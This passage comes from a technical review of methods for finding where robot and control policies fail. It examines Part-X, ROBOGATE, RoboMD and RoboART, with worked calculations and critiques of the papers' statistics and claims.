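A single Gaussian process with one set of θ values assumes that the score varies at the same pace everywhere. A sudden jump breaks that assumption. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, therefore fit many small Gaussian processes, each to its own box of settings. Their algorithm starts with the whole space as one undecided box and repeats four steps:

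1. In each undecided box, it makes sure that it has at least 10 tested settings, fits a Gaussian process to them, and runs 10 more tests where the model sees the best chance of a new lowest score.
2. It calculates a range for the score at many random points in the box. If every range lies above zero, it marks the box as safe. If every range lies below zero, it marks the box as failing. Otherwise the box stays undecided.
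3. It spreads 100 further tests over the boxes that it has already marked, with more for those where the model gives failure a higher probability. If the new results contradict a label, the box becomes undecided again.
4. It cuts each undecided box in half along a randomly chosen factor.

The search ends when it has used its budget (5,000 tests in these experiments) or has no box left to cut. It stops cutting a box along a factor once the box covers only a thousandth of that factor's range.

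Some boxes on the map remain undecided. The boxes marked as failing give a low estimate of the failing volume, which is the share of all settings that fail, and adding the undecided boxes gives a high one. The two estimates can differ widely. On the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test problem with two inputs, the failing and undecided boxes covered 29% of the space, while random sampling put the true share at 7.6%. Using the Gaussian processes' predictions inside the boxes also gave an estimate of 7.6%.

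On Himmelblau's function, where the failing settings form separate islands, the predictions gave 17.7% and random sampling gave 17.0%. With the 150,000 random samples that Pedrielli and colleagues report, the standard error of the random-sampling figure is about 0.1 percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The 50 repeats of Part-X gave almost identical results, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

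Pedrielli and colleagues also tested a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The factors were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and it failed if it hit the ground within 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with 5,000 simulations in each search, and compared it with 50 random searches.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Lowest clearance found by Part-X (feet) | Estimated failing settings per million |
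|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | −38.5 | 687 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 | 4.9 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 | 3.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.004 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 |

Part-X finds crashes where random search with the same budget mostly or entirely misses them. At a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, the lowest clearance found is just below zero, and at 2,338.5 feet it is just above, so the failure boundary in altitude probably lies between the two. A pass-or-fail record with so few crashes could not have located the boundary that precisely. The estimated volume of the failure region hardly changes between these altitudes, because the model still gives some probability to a crash between the tested angles. At 2,350 feet, the 95% interval for the volume still includes zero. Pedrielli and colleagues leave the engineer to decide whether such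 a small possible volume is tolerable or calls for more tests.

The volume gives every combination of angles equal weight. Converting it to the probability of a crash in service would also require knowing how often pilots get into each combination, just as the risk of dropping a mug depends on how many kitchens have low tables.

### What the guarantee assumes

Pedrielli and colleagues wanted a method that could support certification, so they prove bounds on how much of the space Part-X marks wrongly. The proof assumes that the score is bounded and smooth within each of a set of regions, that each Gaussian process passes a cross-validation check on its first samples, and that the tester knows the parameters governing how fast and how far the score varies. In practice, the program must estimate at least some of these parameters from the same few tests. If the estimates make the score appear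 smoother than it is, the model understates its uncertainty between the tested settings.

The bound itself is also weak at realistic budgets. For each marked box it involves a quantity

δ = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n,

where n is the number of tests in the box, α is a chosen significance level and p is a probability from the box's own model. The guaranteed confidence is the product of (1 − δ) over all the boxes. Taking p = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a box with 100 tests has δ ≈ 0.14. Ten such boxes together give a confidence of only 0.22, and a single box with ten tests has δ ≈ 0.93. A search with 5,000 tests can't give many boxes 100 tests each, so the theorem promises very little about its result. The intervals that Pedrielli and colleagues report for the F-16 come from repeating the search, not from this bound.

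A more basic problem for learned robot policies is that Part-X assumes the same setting always produces the same score, whereas a policy may pick up the mug on one attempt and miss it on the next. A tester could fix the random seed, but the map would then describe only that seed. They could instead run 20 episodes in each setting and map the success rate, but a budget of 5,000 episodes would then cover only 250 settings, and each measured rate would still be uncertain by up to about 0.2. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a surrogate better suited to outcomes that vary between attempts. It fits a Gaussian process to the log-odds of failure, accepts either single outcomes or measured failure rates, and gives the failure boundary by direct calculation.

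### ROBOGATE's 20,000 runs

In *ROBOGATE*, Byungjin Kim uses a simpler surrogate and more factors. The map comes from 20,000 simulated episodes in which a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper picks up and places an object. A scripted controller takes the arm through a fixed sequence of movements, using inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles for each. One of the eight factors is the error in those angles. Because the controller wasn't learned, the map illustrates the method well but doesn't show where a learned policy fails.

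Kim sampled settings in two stages. The first 10,000 runs used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each continuous factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, combining the factors' slices at random. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of these runs. A program then divided each continuous factor's range into ten bins and kept the bins where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. The second 10,000 runs used settings in which all these factors lay within their kept ranges, and 30% of these runs combined low friction with heavy objects. All 20,000 runs, plus 10,000 on another robot, took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

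The second stage was meant to concentrate runs near the failure boundary, but only 31.1% of them landed where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. Kim estimates that uniform sampling within the same narrowed ranges would have placed about 40% there, so the extra focusing seems to have made the targeting worse.

One likely reason is that the program looked at each factor separately. If the arm always succeeded with high-friction objects and always failed with low-friction ones, and there were equal numbers of both at every mass, then every mass would have an average success rate of 50% and look like part of the boundary, even though mass had no effect. Kim takes the second stage's success rate of 63.9% as confirmation that the sampling found the transition zone, but that average could equally come from a mixture of settings where the arm nearly always succeeds and settings where it nearly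 always fails.

Kim's other evidence for the second stage is a rise in AUC from 0.754 to 0.780. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.780 indicates a useful but far from perfect model, though Kim estimates that chance variation between episodes would limit even an ideal one to 0.85–0.90. The rise doesn't show that the second stage was worth running, because the fair comparison is with 20,000 uniform runs. *ROBOGATE* gives an AUC of 0.754 for those, but that figure comes from the first 10,000 alone.

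### Deriving the boundary for friction and mass

To draw a boundary, Kim fitted a logistic regression to two of the factors, the friction coefficient μ and the object's mass m in kilograms. The model assumes that the log-odds of success follow a simple formula:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm.

The last term is the interaction, which makes the effect of friction depend on mass. Raising μ by 0.1 adds 0.36 to the log-odds for a 0.1 kg object but only 0.23 for a 1 kg object.

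On the boundary for c = 0.5, P is one half, so P/(1 − P) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Setting the right-hand side to zero and collecting the terms in μ gives

μ(3.691 − 1.400m) = 1.469 + 0.419m,

and therefore

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The required friction is 1.511/3.551 ≈ 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 1.888/2.291 ≈ 0.82 for a 1 kg object. *ROBOGATE* gives the same 0.43 for the light object but 0.62 for the heavy one, which doesn't follow from its equation. According to the equation, a friction of 0.62 is enough only up to about 0.64 kg, and at 1 kg it would mean success in 39% of attempts. Above 1.41 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value in the simulations, so the model predicts mostly failure at every friction value simulated.

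Replacing zero with ln[c/(1 − c)] in the same formula gives the boundary for any other success rate c. A 50% success rate is a very low standard, and Kim recommends that a policy reach 92% before deployment. At c = 0.92, a 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 1.11, and no friction in the tested range is enough for objects heavier than roughly 0.25 kg.

Mapping two factors together can also show when separate limits on each are too loose. Kim suggests keeping friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. An object with a friction of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kg satisfies both limits, but the fitted model gives it a 35% chance of success.

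The interaction itself is easy to misread. The model predicts these success rates at two levels of each factor:

| | Mass 0.1 kg | Mass 1.0 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.8 | 79% | 49% |
| Friction 0.2 | 31% | 19% |

The negative interaction coefficient means that, in log-odds, low friction and high mass together do less harm than their separate effects would predict, although Kim takes it as confirmation that they do more. A logistic model without the interaction term that matched the other three cells would predict 10% success when friction is low and mass is high, but the actual rate is 19%. If you multiply success rates instead, as *LIBERO-Plus* did with changed backgrounds and cameras, there is practically no interaction. Low friction leaves 39% of the original successes and high mass leaves 61%, so applying both reductions to the original 79% success rate gives 19%. Whether two factors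 interact therefore depends on the scale, and a buyer with heavy, slippery objects would do better to ask for the success rate under those conditions.

### A smooth curve through many different failures

Each rate on the friction–mass map is an average over the other six factors. At a setting on the curve, the arm may pick up each object half the time, or it may always pick up small objects and always drop large ones. To use the map for a particular object, an engineer would want to fix its size and shape as well, which leaves far fewer runs. The averages also depend on which combinations the simulator drew. Kim acknowledges that the sampling varied mass and size independently, whereas in a warehouse larger objects usually weigh more.

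The formula also restricts the boundary to a single smooth curve over the tested range, with failures on one side and successes on the other. If the gripper drops objects of a certain weight only near the edge of the table, the formula averages those failures with the successes elsewhere, and the boundary doesn't show them. Part-X can find separate pockets of failure if it happens to run a test in or near each one. Its undecided boxes at least show where the result is uncertain, which the logistic curve does not.

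The failures on one side of the curve don't all have the same cause either. In Kim's runs with friction above 0.77, collisions were the most common failure, at 43%, while at most lower values the most common was running out of time. According to Kim, a slippery object makes the gripper lose its hold repeatedly, while a firm grasp leaves more chances to hit an obstacle. Adding rubber to the fingertips might therefore move many settings across the predicted boundary without preventing those collisions. A UR5e arm with a suction gripper succeeded in 74.3% of 10,000 runs, and all of its failures were missed grasps. Its simulations covered only five factors, which didn't include friction, so its success rate can't be fairly compared with the other robot's.

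The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of factors. With eight factors, 10,000 evenly spread runs are equivalent to a grid with only about three values per factor, because the eighth root of 10,000 is 3.2. (*ROBOGATE* gives 5.6, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The logistic fit fills the gaps between runs by assuming a simple formula. Part-X assumes less, so it needs more tests. Halving the space once along each of eight factors makes 256 boxes, which at 20 tests per box need 5,120 tests. That is more than the whole budget in the experiments of Pedrielli and colleagues, whose examples had two or three factors.

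### No map for the learned policies

Kim also tested seven VLA models in the same simulator, on 68 scenarios that ranged from ordinary conditions to dim light, clutter and slippery surfaces. All seven failed every scenario, while the scripted controller succeeded in all 68. (The abstract still gives Octo-Small a 30.9% success rate, but the detailed results list it with 0 out of 68.) After further training on LIBERO-Spatial, a group of LIBERO tasks, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of episodes there, but it failed all of Kim's scenarios, each time by missing the grasp.

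Kim attributes this to differences in how the two simulators render images, calculate contacts and model objects. That may well be right, but a fault in the connection between the models and the simulator would produce the same result. Kim rules out such a fault because the scripted controller succeeded in the same scenes. But that controller presumably doesn't need the camera images or the step that converts a model's output into joint movements, so its success doesn't show that either works correctly. Kim does suspect that the movements are wrongly scaled for one of the models, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenarios. To help distinguish between the two explanations, one could feed the models recorded images from their training data and check whether the arm moves as it should.

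A policy that fails everywhere, even under ordinary conditions, has no failure boundary to map, whatever the cause. From the 68 scenarios, we can conclude that each model's success rate in this set-up is probably below 5%, but not whether friction, mass or lighting would affect the same model once it worked. The important factors for a policy that relies on camera images may also be quite different from those in the map of the scripted controller.

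### From the simulated boundary to a real one

Both maps describe simulators. Simulation errors matter most near a failure boundary, where small changes can turn success into failure. If the simulator treats a gripper pad as slightly less slippery than it is, heavy objects with smooth surfaces and light ones with rough surfaces may still behave as predicted, but some objects in between may slip when the simulator predicts that they will be held. Learned video simulators can misplace the boundary too. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out that predictions from simulation are unreliable when a system's behavior is only partly known, but that collecting failures on the real machine is expensive and can be dangerous.

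Kim did not test the boundary on a real arm. He expects the general trends to carry over even if the exact thresholds do not, and plans 500 runs on a real Franka with settings from the zones that were safe and dangerous in simulation. Those runs could confirm the expected trend that slippery, heavy objects are harder to pick up. To check the boundary's position, he would also need real runs close to it, for example with 1 kg objects at frictions of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, where the fitted model predicts success rates of 37%, 49% and 60%. With 50 runs at each friction, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large error in the boundary's position but not an error of 0.1 in friction.

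## Training a second agent to look for failures: RoboMD

Part-X and ROBOGATE search over factors with numerical values, such as an angle or a friction coefficient. But much of what varies in a kitchen has no obvious numerical value. A loaf of bread, for example, differs from a milk carton in shape, colour, stiffness and texture at once, so the two can't be placed on a single scale. Part-X and ROBOGATE also run the controller at every setting they try, which is rarely practical on a real robot arm.

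RoboMD, developed by Sagar and colleagues, addresses both problems. It trains a neural network to turn an image and a short description of a scene into 512 numbers that give the scene's position in a shared space. A second agent then searches that space for positions where the robot is likely to fail. RoboMD treats the robot's policy as a black box and needs only records of its attempts.

### Positions that depend on outcomes

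The tester first runs the policy under variations that experience suggests may make it fail. For lifting a cube in a simulator, Sagar and colleagues used 21 variations: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four kinds of lighting. Each record contains a camera image, a sentence such as "Change the can color to red", and a label for success or failure.

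One pretrained network processes the image and another, the text half of a model called CLIP, processes the sentence. A further layer combines their outputs into the 512 numbers, called an embedding. During training, a classifier has to predict success or failure from the embedding. A second objective, the contrastive loss, acts on pairs of attempts. If two attempts lie a distance d apart, their loss is

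- d, if they had the same outcome;
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed.

Here m is a margin that the tester chooses. With m = 1, two failures 0.3 apart have a loss of 0.3, while a failure and a success 0.3 apart have a loss of 0.7. Training reduces the total loss, so it pulls outcomes of the same kind together and pushes failures and successes at least 1 apart.

This loss does not depend on why an attempt failed. It would pull together the positions of a red table that confuses the policy's vision and a tiny cube that slips from the gripper. If training reduced the loss to zero, all failures would share one position and nobody could rank them. In practice the variations stay distinct. Sagar and colleagues compared the similarities between variations with an ideal in which each variation resembles only itself, and measured a mean squared error of 0.18. The error was 0.62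 without the text and 0.84 without the contrastive loss. Some of the separation may come from the sentences, since each one names its variation.

The embedding must also change gradually as the scene does if it is to predict outcomes under new conditions. Sagar and colleagues checked this with five attempts to pick up a cube under red light of decreasing intensity. The policy failed under the two strongest lights and succeeded under the other three. Distances in the embedding from the first attempt rose steadily, from 0.22 to 0.55, 0.58 and 0.67, with the largest jump between the last failure and the first success. This is encouraging for lighting, but five attempts that varied only the light don't show that the embedding will place a new object near objects with the same outcome.

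### A search that doesn't run the robot

The second agent learns by reinforcement learning, using a common algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the agent's behaviour in small steps and rewards it for varying its choices. Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes a position, which can be any list of 512 numbers.
2. A program finds the labelled attempt whose embedding is nearest.
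3. The program treats that attempt's recorded outcome as the outcome at the proposed position and calculates a reward.
4. After a failure the search starts afresh. After a success it continues from the new position.

For a failure, the reward is K/(D + 1) − 5N, where K is a constant, D grows with the distance from the labelled attempts, and N is the number of times in a row the agent has made the same choice. If K is 30 (an invented value) and D is the distance to the nearest attempt, a proposal exactly at a labelled failure earns 30, and one at a distance of 0.5 earns 20, or 15 if it repeats the previous choice. Successes earn a negative reward, which is most negative near a labelled success. The agent therefore learns to move towards known failures and away from known successes.

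This loop involves no new robot runs. In an example from Sagar and colleagues' slides, the nearest known neighbour of a random position is a Fanta bottle, so the program looks up the attempt with that bottle. The code for *From Mystery to Mastery*, an earlier version of the work, also finds the nearest known variation, but then applies it in the simulator and runs the policy again. Anyone reusing the code should check which version they have.

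Looking up outcomes saves a lot of time. An example command for the earlier code trains the agent for 50,000 steps, which would take about 35 days on a real arm at one minute per attempt. Sagar and colleagues report roughly 12 hours of training per task on one graphics card, and the robot is needed only for the labelled attempts.

However, the search adds no information about the robot. Suppose bread lies closest to a milk carton that the arm dropped. Every proposal near bread then counts as a failure, even if the arm can grip bread, and another million steps would repeat the mistake. For the same reason, the search would miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by labelled successes. Part-X can correct such errors because it runs new tests where its model's predictions are uncertain, whereas RoboMD's distance penalty keeps the agent close to conditions already tested.

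Chance can also mislead the search. In the mug example, the arm succeeds 65% of the time with the 70 cm table, so a single labelled attempt has a 35% chance of marking that height as a failure. The agent also can't discover that two changes cause failure together unless a labelled attempt includes both.

A simpler version of RoboMD does handle combinations of changes, but only changes from a fixed list. The agent applies one change after another, such as a black table, then half the light, then a different table size, until the robot fails. In the earlier code, this version runs the policy in the simulator after every change.

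### Reading the agent's choices as a ranking

Once trained, the agent has a probability distribution over the positions it might propose next. Sagar and colleagues interpret this distribution as a map of how likely failure is. It is a Gaussian in 512 dimensions, so the probability of any exact position is zero, but the densities at two positions can be compared. If bread is 1 unit from the centre of the distribution, a Sprite can is 2 units away, and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, the ratio of densities is

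exp((2² − 1²)/2) ≈ 4.5,

and bread ranks as the more dangerous object.

Someone must supply a picture and a description of bread before RoboMD can place it in the space. The agent can visit positions that match no listed variation, but RoboMD has no way to turn a position back into a scene, and Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some positions correspond to nothing physically possible. So a tester has to think of a new variation, such as a wet chopping board, before RoboMD can rank it.

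The ratio of 4.5 describes how much the agent prefers one position to another, not how much more often the arm drops bread there. The difference is easy to see with a fixed list, because the agent's probabilities must add up to 1, whereas the failure rates at the five table heights in the mug example add up to 1.75. The agent's preferences may still rank the conditions correctly by failure rate, but the ranking is harder to rely on when the failing conditions form several clusters. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the agent's proposals from any one position can centre on only one cluster.

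Sagar and colleagues suggest using the distance to the nearest labelled attempt as a measure of confidence. A large distance would warn a tester that bread is unlike anything in the data. The measure wouldn't help if it placed bread close to the milk carton but bread behaved differently.

### What the theorems assume

Sagar and colleagues support the method with three theorems. The first builds on an established result about reward shaping. Give every position s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a long search, the additions sum to

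[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything except the starting potential cancels or fades away. The agent can't change where it starts, so the additions can speed up learning without altering which behaviour is best.

The proof needs Φ(s) to be a single number, but Sagar and colleagues set it equal to the embedding, which is a vector of 512 numbers. The proof also assumes that the reward adds a difference in potential, whereas RoboMD's reward divides by a distance. It is hard to see how the theorem applies to the agent they trained.

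According to the second theorem, the agent can locate the failure boundary to any chosen precision with a reasonable number of queries. This assumes that the predicted failure probabilities are already accurate, change smoothly, and move steadily away from one half on either side of the boundary. It also assumes a reward for exploring uncertain positions, but RoboMD uses a penalty on repeated choices instead. The biggest problem is the assumption that each query reveals something new about the outcome. RoboMD's queries return existing labels, so more queries can't locate the boundary more precisely than the labelled attempts allow.

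The third theorem states that shaping speeds up learning if it reduces two kinds of error in the agent's estimates, but it assumes this reduction, which is most of what one would want to prove. None of the three theorems gives an upper bound on how often RoboMD will be wrong about a condition missing from its data.

### The test against vision-language models

For the main comparison, Sagar and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of attempts, each with one success and one failure, and counted how often a method ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The robot policy had learned by imitation to lift a cube, fit a square nut over a peg, and pick and place an object.

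| Method | Lift | Square | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% | 38.0% |

(Sagar and colleagues print an average of 33.3 for GPT-4o without examples, but its three scores average 44.3.)

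RoboMD scores well above the others, but some of the other scores are suspiciously low. Qwen2-VL ranks only 24.6% of the Square pairs correctly, while a model that couldn't tell success from failure should score about 50%. Something systematic must have gone wrong, perhaps a misread question or unusable answers that counted as errors, so the low scores can't be taken as a measure of what the models could see.

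The methods also had different information. RoboMD's embedding was trained on labelled attempts by the same robot policy, while the vision-language models received video frames, a description of the policy and at most five examples. The comparison mostly shows that data about a particular robot helps. It doesn't show that the search helps, because the embedding comes with a classifier that predicts success or failure, and this classifier wasn't one of the baselines. Replacing PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, reduced the average to 52.2%, so a bad search can spoil the ranking. Sagar and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the 500 pairs out of the embedding's training data. If they didn't, the agent may have ranked attempts whose outcomes had already shaped the embedding.

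The headline average is for one type of policy. Across five types and four tasks, the scores range from 61.5% to 88.0% and average 74.4%. Sagar and colleagues also claim in their abstract that RoboMD finds up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than vision-language models, but their tables don't count the vulnerabilities each method found. The closest figure is RoboMD's 23.3-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro in ranking accuracy on Lift, which is a different quantity.

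All three vision-language models date from 2024, and more recent ones may do much better. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested such models as judges of 2,197 real manipulation attempts and found a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. If a judge with that accuracy compared a success with a failure, and guessed at random whenever it gave both the same verdict, it would choose correctly 77% of the time. The attempts in *FailBench* are different, so this isn't a direct comparison with RoboMD's 80.7%, but it suggests that RoboMD is unlikely to lead current models by 26 points.

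Researchers have also built specialised failure detectors. Pacaud, Garcia Pinel and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian*, report consistent improvements on three new tasks with a real UR5 arm, especially under changed conditions. Qi et al. (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, report detection rates up to 30% better than earlier methods. However, Navasardyan and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors did worse than general-purpose models.

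A detector that watches an attempt can't replace a prediction made before it. But the vision-language models in Sagar and colleagues' test were also given recordings of attempts. Giving every method only the starting scene would better test RoboMD's ability to predict failures in advance.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Sagar and colleagues report accuracies of 61%, 68%, 74% and 80% on "21 unseen variations" in four simulated tasks, each with a different type of policy. They don't give the share of variations that caused failure, so we can't tell how accurate it would be to always predict the same outcome. If each variation counts once, the 95% interval around 61% runs from about 40% to 82%, which includes the accuracy expected from random guessing.

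It is also uncertain whether all 21 were new. *From Mystery to Mastery*, by Sagar, Duan and colleagues, describes the same results as covering "21 environment variations", without the word "unseen". The earlier code lists exactly 21 variations for one of the four tasks, stacking cubes, and fewer for the other three. If the embedding was trained on these variations, the accuracies provide little evidence about new conditions.

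The physical test used a UR5e arm and four objects. RoboMD ranked bread as the most likely to cause failure, followed by a red cube, a milk carton and a Sprite can, and the test produced the same order. Only bread was missing from the training data. With the other three in the right order, placing bread at random in one of the four possible positions would have been correct a quarter of the time.

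Similar rankings in simulation are even easier to get right by chance. A red table and green lighting were in the training data, and a black table was not. In each of the four tasks, the two tables caused failure equally often and green lighting less often. RoboMD ranked the red table first, the black table second and the lighting last. Because the tables tied, either could have come first, so a black table placed at random would be in an acceptable position two times out of three, and in all four tasks about 20% of the time.

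For a convincing test, someone could withhold a whole category of conditions from training, such as every lighting change, rank those conditions by predicted likelihood of failure, and then run the policy 20 times under each. With a dozen or more new conditions, a correct ranking would be hard to get by luck.

### Choosing training data with the ranking

A ranking can also guide the collection of new training data. Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned the cube-lifting policy on data from different sets of failing variations:

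| Fine-tuning data | Size | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| RoboMD's top three failures | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three failures, without RoboMD's ranking | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All known failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

Fine-tuning on RoboMD's three choices improved the policy more than fine-tuning on all the known failures, with a seventh of the data. (Sagar and colleagues describe the 85.5% result in their text as fine-tuning on "randomly selected failures", but their tables and slides label it as all failures.) RoboMD's choices also outperformed the other set of three by 17 points with the same amount of data.

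One comparison set isn't enough to establish that advantage, though. Going from five failures to six lowered accuracy by more than 16 points, to below its level before fine-tuning, so the result evidently depends heavily on which failures are used, or on chance in training. Repeating the experiment with many random sets of three failures would show how unusual an accuracy of 92.8% is.

The three failures also came from variations that the tester already knew. Running the policy 20 times under each of the 21 variations would take 420 episodes and measure their failure rates directly, without an embedding or a second agent. RoboMD would have to beat the baseline of ranking known variations by those measured rates.

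## Predicting failure from edited camera images: RoboART

RoboMD needs labelled successes and failures from varied conditions to produce a ranking. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement in *Predictive Red Teaming*. Red teaming means deliberately looking for conditions that make a system fail. In the predictive version, the tester has the policy, its success rate in nominal conditions and camera images from those conditions. The tester must rank environment factors by how much each would lower the policy's success rate, and predict the success rate under each, without running the robot in any changed condition.

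An engineer who wants to know what to fix first needs only the ranking, but someone deciding whether to install the robot also needs the success rates. Majumdar and colleagues propose RoboART, which edits photographs instead of changing the room. An image-editing model recolors the table or adds a person, and a program measures how far the edited image is from anything in the policy's training data.

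### Editing the opening images

The tester first lists the changes to try. For each change, a program takes images from the first moment of nominal episodes that the policy didn't train on and passes them to Imagen 3, Google's image generator, with a written instruction. To add a rubbish bin, for example, the instruction is to put a large black bin at the edge of the mat and keep everything on the mat as it was. The program edits the images from the robot's overhead and wrist cameras separately.

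Image generators don't always follow instructions, so the program makes four versions of each image. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares them with the original and picks the best, or discards the image if none shows the requested change. The model rejected many acceptable edits when given the full editing instruction, so Majumdar and colleagues gave it a shortened one. This step checks that the picture matches the instruction, but not that the robot's cameras would produce a similar image in a real room.

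### From distance to a predicted success rate

Before a policy chooses its actions, its network turns the camera images into an embedding. RoboMD trains a separate embedding on outcomes, whereas RoboART uses the policy's own, so two scenes are close together if the policy represents them in similar ways. For embeddings u and v, the cosine distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. An edited image's anomaly score is its average distance from the k nearest training images. With k = 5 and distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, the score is 0.04.

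RoboART then needs a threshold above which a score counts as anomalous. It chooses the threshold so that, in nominal conditions, the share of images above it roughly equals the policy's failure rate. With n held-out nominal images and a nominal success rate R, the threshold τ is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)R⌉

when the n scores are in order from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up.

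Suppose there are 199 held-out images and the policy succeeds in 65% of nominal episodes. Then (199 + 1) × 0.65 = 130, so τ is the 130th smallest score. The program next scores 100 images edited to show a different table height, and 88 of them exceed τ. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies:

1 − 88/100 = 12%.

### What the threshold guarantees

This way of choosing τ comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use scores on held-out examples to give guarantees about new ones. Suppose the robot takes one more nominal image from the same source as the other 199. Its score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions in the combined order. The new score exceeds the 130th smallest of the old scores only if it lands in one of the top 70 positions, which has a probability of 70/200 = 0.35. This holds for any embedding and any distribution of scores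 (ties can only lower the probability).

The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on nominal images to 35% on average. That rate would be far too high for an alarm on a working robot, but RoboART needs a high rate because it then treats the share of flagged images as a failure rate.

This derivation doesn't depend on whether any particular episode succeeded. If the program gave each image a random number instead of a distance, about 35% of nominal images would still exceed the threshold, and the program would still correctly predict 65% success in nominal conditions. But it would also predict 65% for a red lamp, a lower table or a completely dark room. The method guarantees agreement in nominal conditions, so that agreement is not evidence that its predictions are accurate when conditions change.

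*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to image classifiers. The method finds a confidence threshold such that the share of familiar images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. It then uses the share of new images below that threshold as the predicted error rate. In the paper's experiments, its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

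They also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Accuracy in the new place depends on how its images relate to the correct answers. A tester has to assume something about that relationship, even with complete knowledge of the familiar data and unlimited unlabelled images from the new place. For example, a robot might see identical opening images in two kitchens, one with ordinary mugs and the other with mugs weighted with lead. Any method that uses only those images must predict the same success rate for both. RoboART assumes that the share of unfamiliar images matches the share of failures under every change on the list, and the only way to check this is to run the robot.

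### Twelve changes on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues checked it in more than 500 trials with a Kuka arm, which had to grasp an object that an operator had marked in the camera image. They trained two policies on over 3,000 demonstrations with blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit, all on a pink background under the same lighting. Both policies generate movements by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The hybrid policy picks a point for a motion planner to reach and takes over the detailed movement near the object, while the plain diffusion policy produces detailed movements throughout. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials.

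The experimenters then ran each policy at least 20 times under each of twelve changes. They made the lighting or the table background red, green or blue. They also added a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle, had a person stand close to the table, or changed the table's height.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the hybrid policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the change in table height would do much more harm. Someone who knew the training data could easily have expected the opposite, because the demonstrations included many object positions but nobody standing that close.

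Over all twelve changes, the rank correlation between predicted and measured harm was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the plain one. This measure, Spearman's ρ, is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If no two changes tie, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(12 × 143),

where d is the difference between a change's predicted and measured ranks. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predicted ranks were typically off by about two places.

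That score is hard to achieve by luck, but knowing the broad types of change would be enough. For the hybrid policy, the new height did the most harm, coloured lights and backgrounds did moderate harm, and the added objects and the person did little. If the measured ranking follows this grouping exactly, someone who knew only the grouping and ordered the changes within each group at random would score 0.81 on average. The result is good evidence that RoboART can distinguish a moved table from a bin, but weak evidence that it can distinguish a red lamp from a blue one. It would help to know how well robotics engineers can predict the ranking without software.

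The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the plain one. Majumdar and colleagues consider even the larger error to be roughly within the noise of 20 trials. A single rate measured in 20 trials is indeed uncertain by about 0.2, but chance errors are usually smaller than that, so their average over twelve changes should be too. If the true anomaly rates equalled the true failure rates, chance in the 20 trials and the 100 edited images would produce an average error of only about 0.10. Chance alone could therefore explain the hybrid policy's errors, but the plain policy's probably include real mistakes.

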